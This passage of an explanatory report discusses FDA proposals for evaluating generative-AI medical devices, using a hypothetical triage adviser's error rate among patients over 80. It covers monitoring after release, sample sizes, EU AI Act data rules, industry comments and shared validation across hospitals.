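Not every product would need the fifth. A retrospective evaluation of the adviser could be the targeted evaluation a nursing home would want, if the company drew its cases from people over 80. But a test on 1,000 past cases that include 40 such people would also count. The ranking reflects how realistic the test is and how exposed patients are to the product, not who the patients were. A randomized trial in adults under 65 ranks highest, yet 451 past messages from people similar to a nursing home's residents would be better evidence of the error rate among those residents.

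The number of cases required is also undecided. The FDA asks commenters how companies should choose endpoints and sample sizes when a study isn't built around traditional measures of effectiveness. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, expects these choices to be the hard part, since the five methods all have precedents with other devices.

The FDA has also not settled what a product's performance should be compared with. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". The choice matters a great deal for groups that clinicians themselves find difficult. Suppose clinicians choose the wrong level of urgency for 7% of younger patients and 14% of those over 80. An adviser that is wrong on 13% of the older group would do better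 than the clinicians but still exceed the 10% error rate the company promised. A buyer might reasonably accept it, but should know which standard it met.

The FDA would require graders, whether people or AI, to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. An independent AI grader would still need to be checked against doctors' judgments for the specific patient group.

### The model underneath

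The FDA said in 2024 that developers often can't know everything in their training data, and a company that only rents a model knows less. The agency now proposes a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, and companies that build on the model could, with permission, refer to it without seeing it. The FDA would like the file to include the origin of the training data, known failures in health care, benchmark results for subgroups and a commitment to give notice of updates. The file would not authorize the model for any use, so the triage company would still have to test its own product.

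For a claim about people over 80, the origin of the training data is probably the least useful item on that list, because the make-up of training data poorly predicts a model's errors in a group. Information about the data could still help show whether the test cases had leaked into training. Notice of updates is more useful, because a developer can change the model without the triage company doing anything.

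Developers may submit few files under the scheme. The FDA refers to the "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers might take part to attract medical customers.

### Less evidence before release, more after it

In its most consequential proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a product before release if the company monitored it more closely afterwards. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in the patients, the data or the model.

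Innolitics has lobbied for this trade since 2024, and its clients would benefit from it. It argues that a study before release tests only one version of a product, frozen months before launch, in one population. It also argues that such a study can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

Much depends on how quickly monitoring can detect a high error rate. Suppose the company releases the adviser with little evidence on people over 80, and its error rate for them is 16.4%, not the promised 10%. Doctors would have to review about 200 of these patients' cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 10%. At 100 reviews a month, that takes two months. If 2,000 people over 80 use the service each month, they will have received about 260 more wrong recommendations by then than they would have at a 10% error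 rate.

That calculation assumes that the doctors review only patients over 80. If they review 100 random conversations a month and 4% come from this group, they will see about four such cases a month and need more than four years to review the same number. Monitoring can replace evidence about a named group only if the company deliberately samples that group.

A shadow deployment could supply the same 200 cases in the same two months without giving anybody bad advice. It can't show what patients would do with the advice, but it removes much of the reason to release first, at least for a group this large. Releasing first makes more sense for a rare disease. If one user in 1,000 has it, a company might need years to gather enough cases from one advice line, while a product used at many sites could collect them sooner.

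Monitoring can also miss errors that a planned test would catch. If the adviser wrongly tells an 85-year-old to stay at home, the patient may die there or go to a hospital that never reports back to the company. The company would have to follow up the patients it samples instead of waiting for complaints.

Lenz doubts the FDA will go through with the trade. Earlier guidance already let the agency accept data collected after release to settle remaining questions about some devices, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks some ideas for control after release may need new legal powers, a question the FDA left out of the paper.

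### What existing rules and drafts ask about patient groups

The FDA has been more specific about patient groups in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI device software, which covers AI devices in general. In the text reproduced by Innolitics, the FDA recommends that companies gather evidence on whether people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages benefit "similarly" from a device. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes validation under the draft as including explicit efforts to find performance differences between subpopulations. The draft's table of contents also lists sections on monitoring and on the public summary of the submission.

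"Similarly" implies a comparison between groups, but the triage company's claim is about one group's error rate. An adviser that was wrong on 20% of patients of every age would perform similarly across ages and still not meet the company's claim. Guidance also doesn't bind companies, even when final, although FDA reviewers can ask for more evidence on a particular device.

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the FDA had authorized more than 1,240 AI devices, over 96% of them through this process. The public summaries of authorized devices give little information about patient groups. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan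 et al., 2024) examined the documents for 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the patients tested, and 81.6% did not report their age. A nursing home can't tell from such a summary whether the company analyzed these groups and left out the results.

Few precedents exist for products like the adviser. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The two may differ over what counts, because Innolitics says UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. That design is much safer than letting a model choose the level of urgency, so its clearance sets little precedent for the adviser.

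Under European Union law, Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the company intends to use the system, and must take account of the setting. For test data, this comes close to requiring targeted evaluation. For training data taken from the web, developers could probably show compliance only by arguing that the data cover what the purpose requires.

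If developing a system involves no training of AI models, the rule applies only to the test data, which may help companies that buy their models. It is not obvious whether this exception covers a company that writes instructions for somebody else's trained model.

The Act as passed in 2024 set its requirements to start in August 2026 for a list of high-risk uses, including triage of emergency patients, and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside certification. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

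Neither Article 10 nor the American papers specify a number of patients or a maximum error rate for a group, so a company has to choose both.

### What companies and hospitals told the FDA

The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and device makers all submitted comments.

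The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to testing for general "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the agency to evaluate specific tasks under defined conditions of use and to find out where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. This is close to the case for targeted evaluation, although its examples are tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate, rather than kinds of patients. Applied to patients, the same principle would require a company that sells to nursing homes to provide results for people over 80.

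The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it directly. It argues that the FDA should consider whether anything checks the output before somebody acts on it. This standard is fair to a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment. It offers little reassurance about the adviser, because nobody checks its advice before an 85-year-old at home acts on it.

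Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that providers' lobby groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the telemedicine lobby also called for manufacturer accountability, along with trial schemes run jointly by federal and state authorities and plans in which a company agrees future changes with the FDA in advance.

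The National Health Council, which speaks for patient organizations, included "rigorous performance consistency and data representativeness" in its recommendations on an earlier FDA document. RAPS reported that the FDA's advisers wanted submissions to describe the intended population and the setting.

### Can evidence from before release ever be enough?

These comments reflect a disagreement among researchers about what testing before release can prove. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, by Van Calster and colleagues (2023), argues that a model's performance will differ between places and over time, so no study can fully validate it. It concludes that researchers should build fewer new models and run more and better tests of the promising ones.

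Youssef and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They argue that a good result at one hospital is too little evidence that a model will work at another, so each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterward. The second version of Epic's sepsis alarm supports their argument. Two health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases, and neither could have learned its threshold from a study at a third hospital.

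Sperrin and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that careful testing within a model's development data may be enough if those data match the population and setting where a hospital will use it, especially if the dataset is large. A study somewhere else then adds little. Evidence from before release can therefore support a claim, provided the claim is narrow. The training data of a broadly trained model can't justify skipping a further study, because nobody can say which patients they represent. But the same reasoning applies to test data, so a company that tests its model on a random sample of a service's own users has done most of what a local validation would do.

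The American Hospital Association told the FDA in December 2025 that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients may lack the staff to keep measuring how well AI tools perform, and that this has kept many of them from adopting the tools. It wants the agency to set monitoring standards for vendors, including performance measures, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and a requirement to inform users.

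The calculations support the hospitals' position. A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires 451 cases and about 225 hours of doctors' time. A small hospital that hears from 300 people over 80 a year would need 18 months to collect the cases, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then. If hospitals had to test a model locally before using it, most small hospitals would go without it, and the patients who already have the fewest doctors nearby would get no benefit from a good product.

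### The case for shared testing

Hospitals could divide the work of testing. Suppose 100 hospitals each have doctors label 50 cases from people over 80, which takes 25 hours per hospital. Together they would have 5,000 labeled cases, in about a ninth of the hours that 100 separate tests would take. If the average error rate across the hospitals is 12%, they could estimate it to within about one percentage point.

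How well the shared result predicts the error rate at a hospital that took no part in the test depends on how much true error rates vary between hospitals. The table shows the margin of error for that hospital's error rate, first from the shared test alone and then after the hospital labels 50 cases and combines them with the shared result by shrinkage.

| Typical variation between hospitals (standard deviation) | Margin from the shared test alone | Margin after adding 50 local cases |
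|---|---|---|
| 1 point | ±2 points | ±2 points |
| 3 points | ±6 points | ±5 points |
| 5 points | ±10 points | ±7 points |

With 50 local cases and no shared test, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Local testing wastes doctors' time if hospitals hardly differ, but it is worth doing if they differ a lot, even though 50 cases leave a wide margin. Finding out how much they differ requires testing at many hospitals. A company that reports only the average from its test sites therefore leaves out what other hospitals most need to know, which is how much the results varied between sites.

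The FDA's questions allow for such a scheme. The agency asks whether qualified third parties could keep hidden test sets, run parts of the assessment or grade the answers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also wants views on how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Hiding the test set would stop models from learning the answers, but it wouldn't make the cases representative. If large teaching hospitals supplied all the cases, small rural hospitals would be as poorly represented as before, so the small hospitals would have to be paid to contribute.

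Conditions change, which is still a good argument for local testing, but hospitals and companies are suited to noticing different changes. If a hospital labels 50 new cases every quarter and the adviser's error rate rises from 12% to 20%, comparing one quarter with the last gives the hospital only about a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. If the cause is a model update that affects every hospital, 20 hospitals pooling a total of 1,000 cases a quarter would almost certainly detect the rise. If the cause is a change at one hospital, such as a new rule that nursing staff must write the messages, the pooled error rate rises only from 12% to 12.4%, which would probably go unnoticed.

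It seems reasonable to make the company responsible for detecting changes in the product, and to ask each hospital to report changes in its patients and procedures. Hospitals need few labels to do this. They can record how old the patients are, who types the messages and what happens to people the adviser told to wait, and ask for a new test when these shift. The hospital association similarly suggested that the FDA's reports of device problems should record shifts between the training data and the patients served. Nobody could record that shift for a model trained on web text, so the patients in the company's test would be a better comparison.

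Some products are used outside hospitals, so no hospital can do this work. According to the minutes of an FDA advisory meeting, the chair noted that many generative AI products now reach consumers directly. People over 80 who write to the triage adviser from home are spread across every hospital's area, and only the company has the log of their messages. For these users, the closest substitute for recurring local validation is for the company to repeat its test after each change to the model, using a new random sample from every group named in its advertising.
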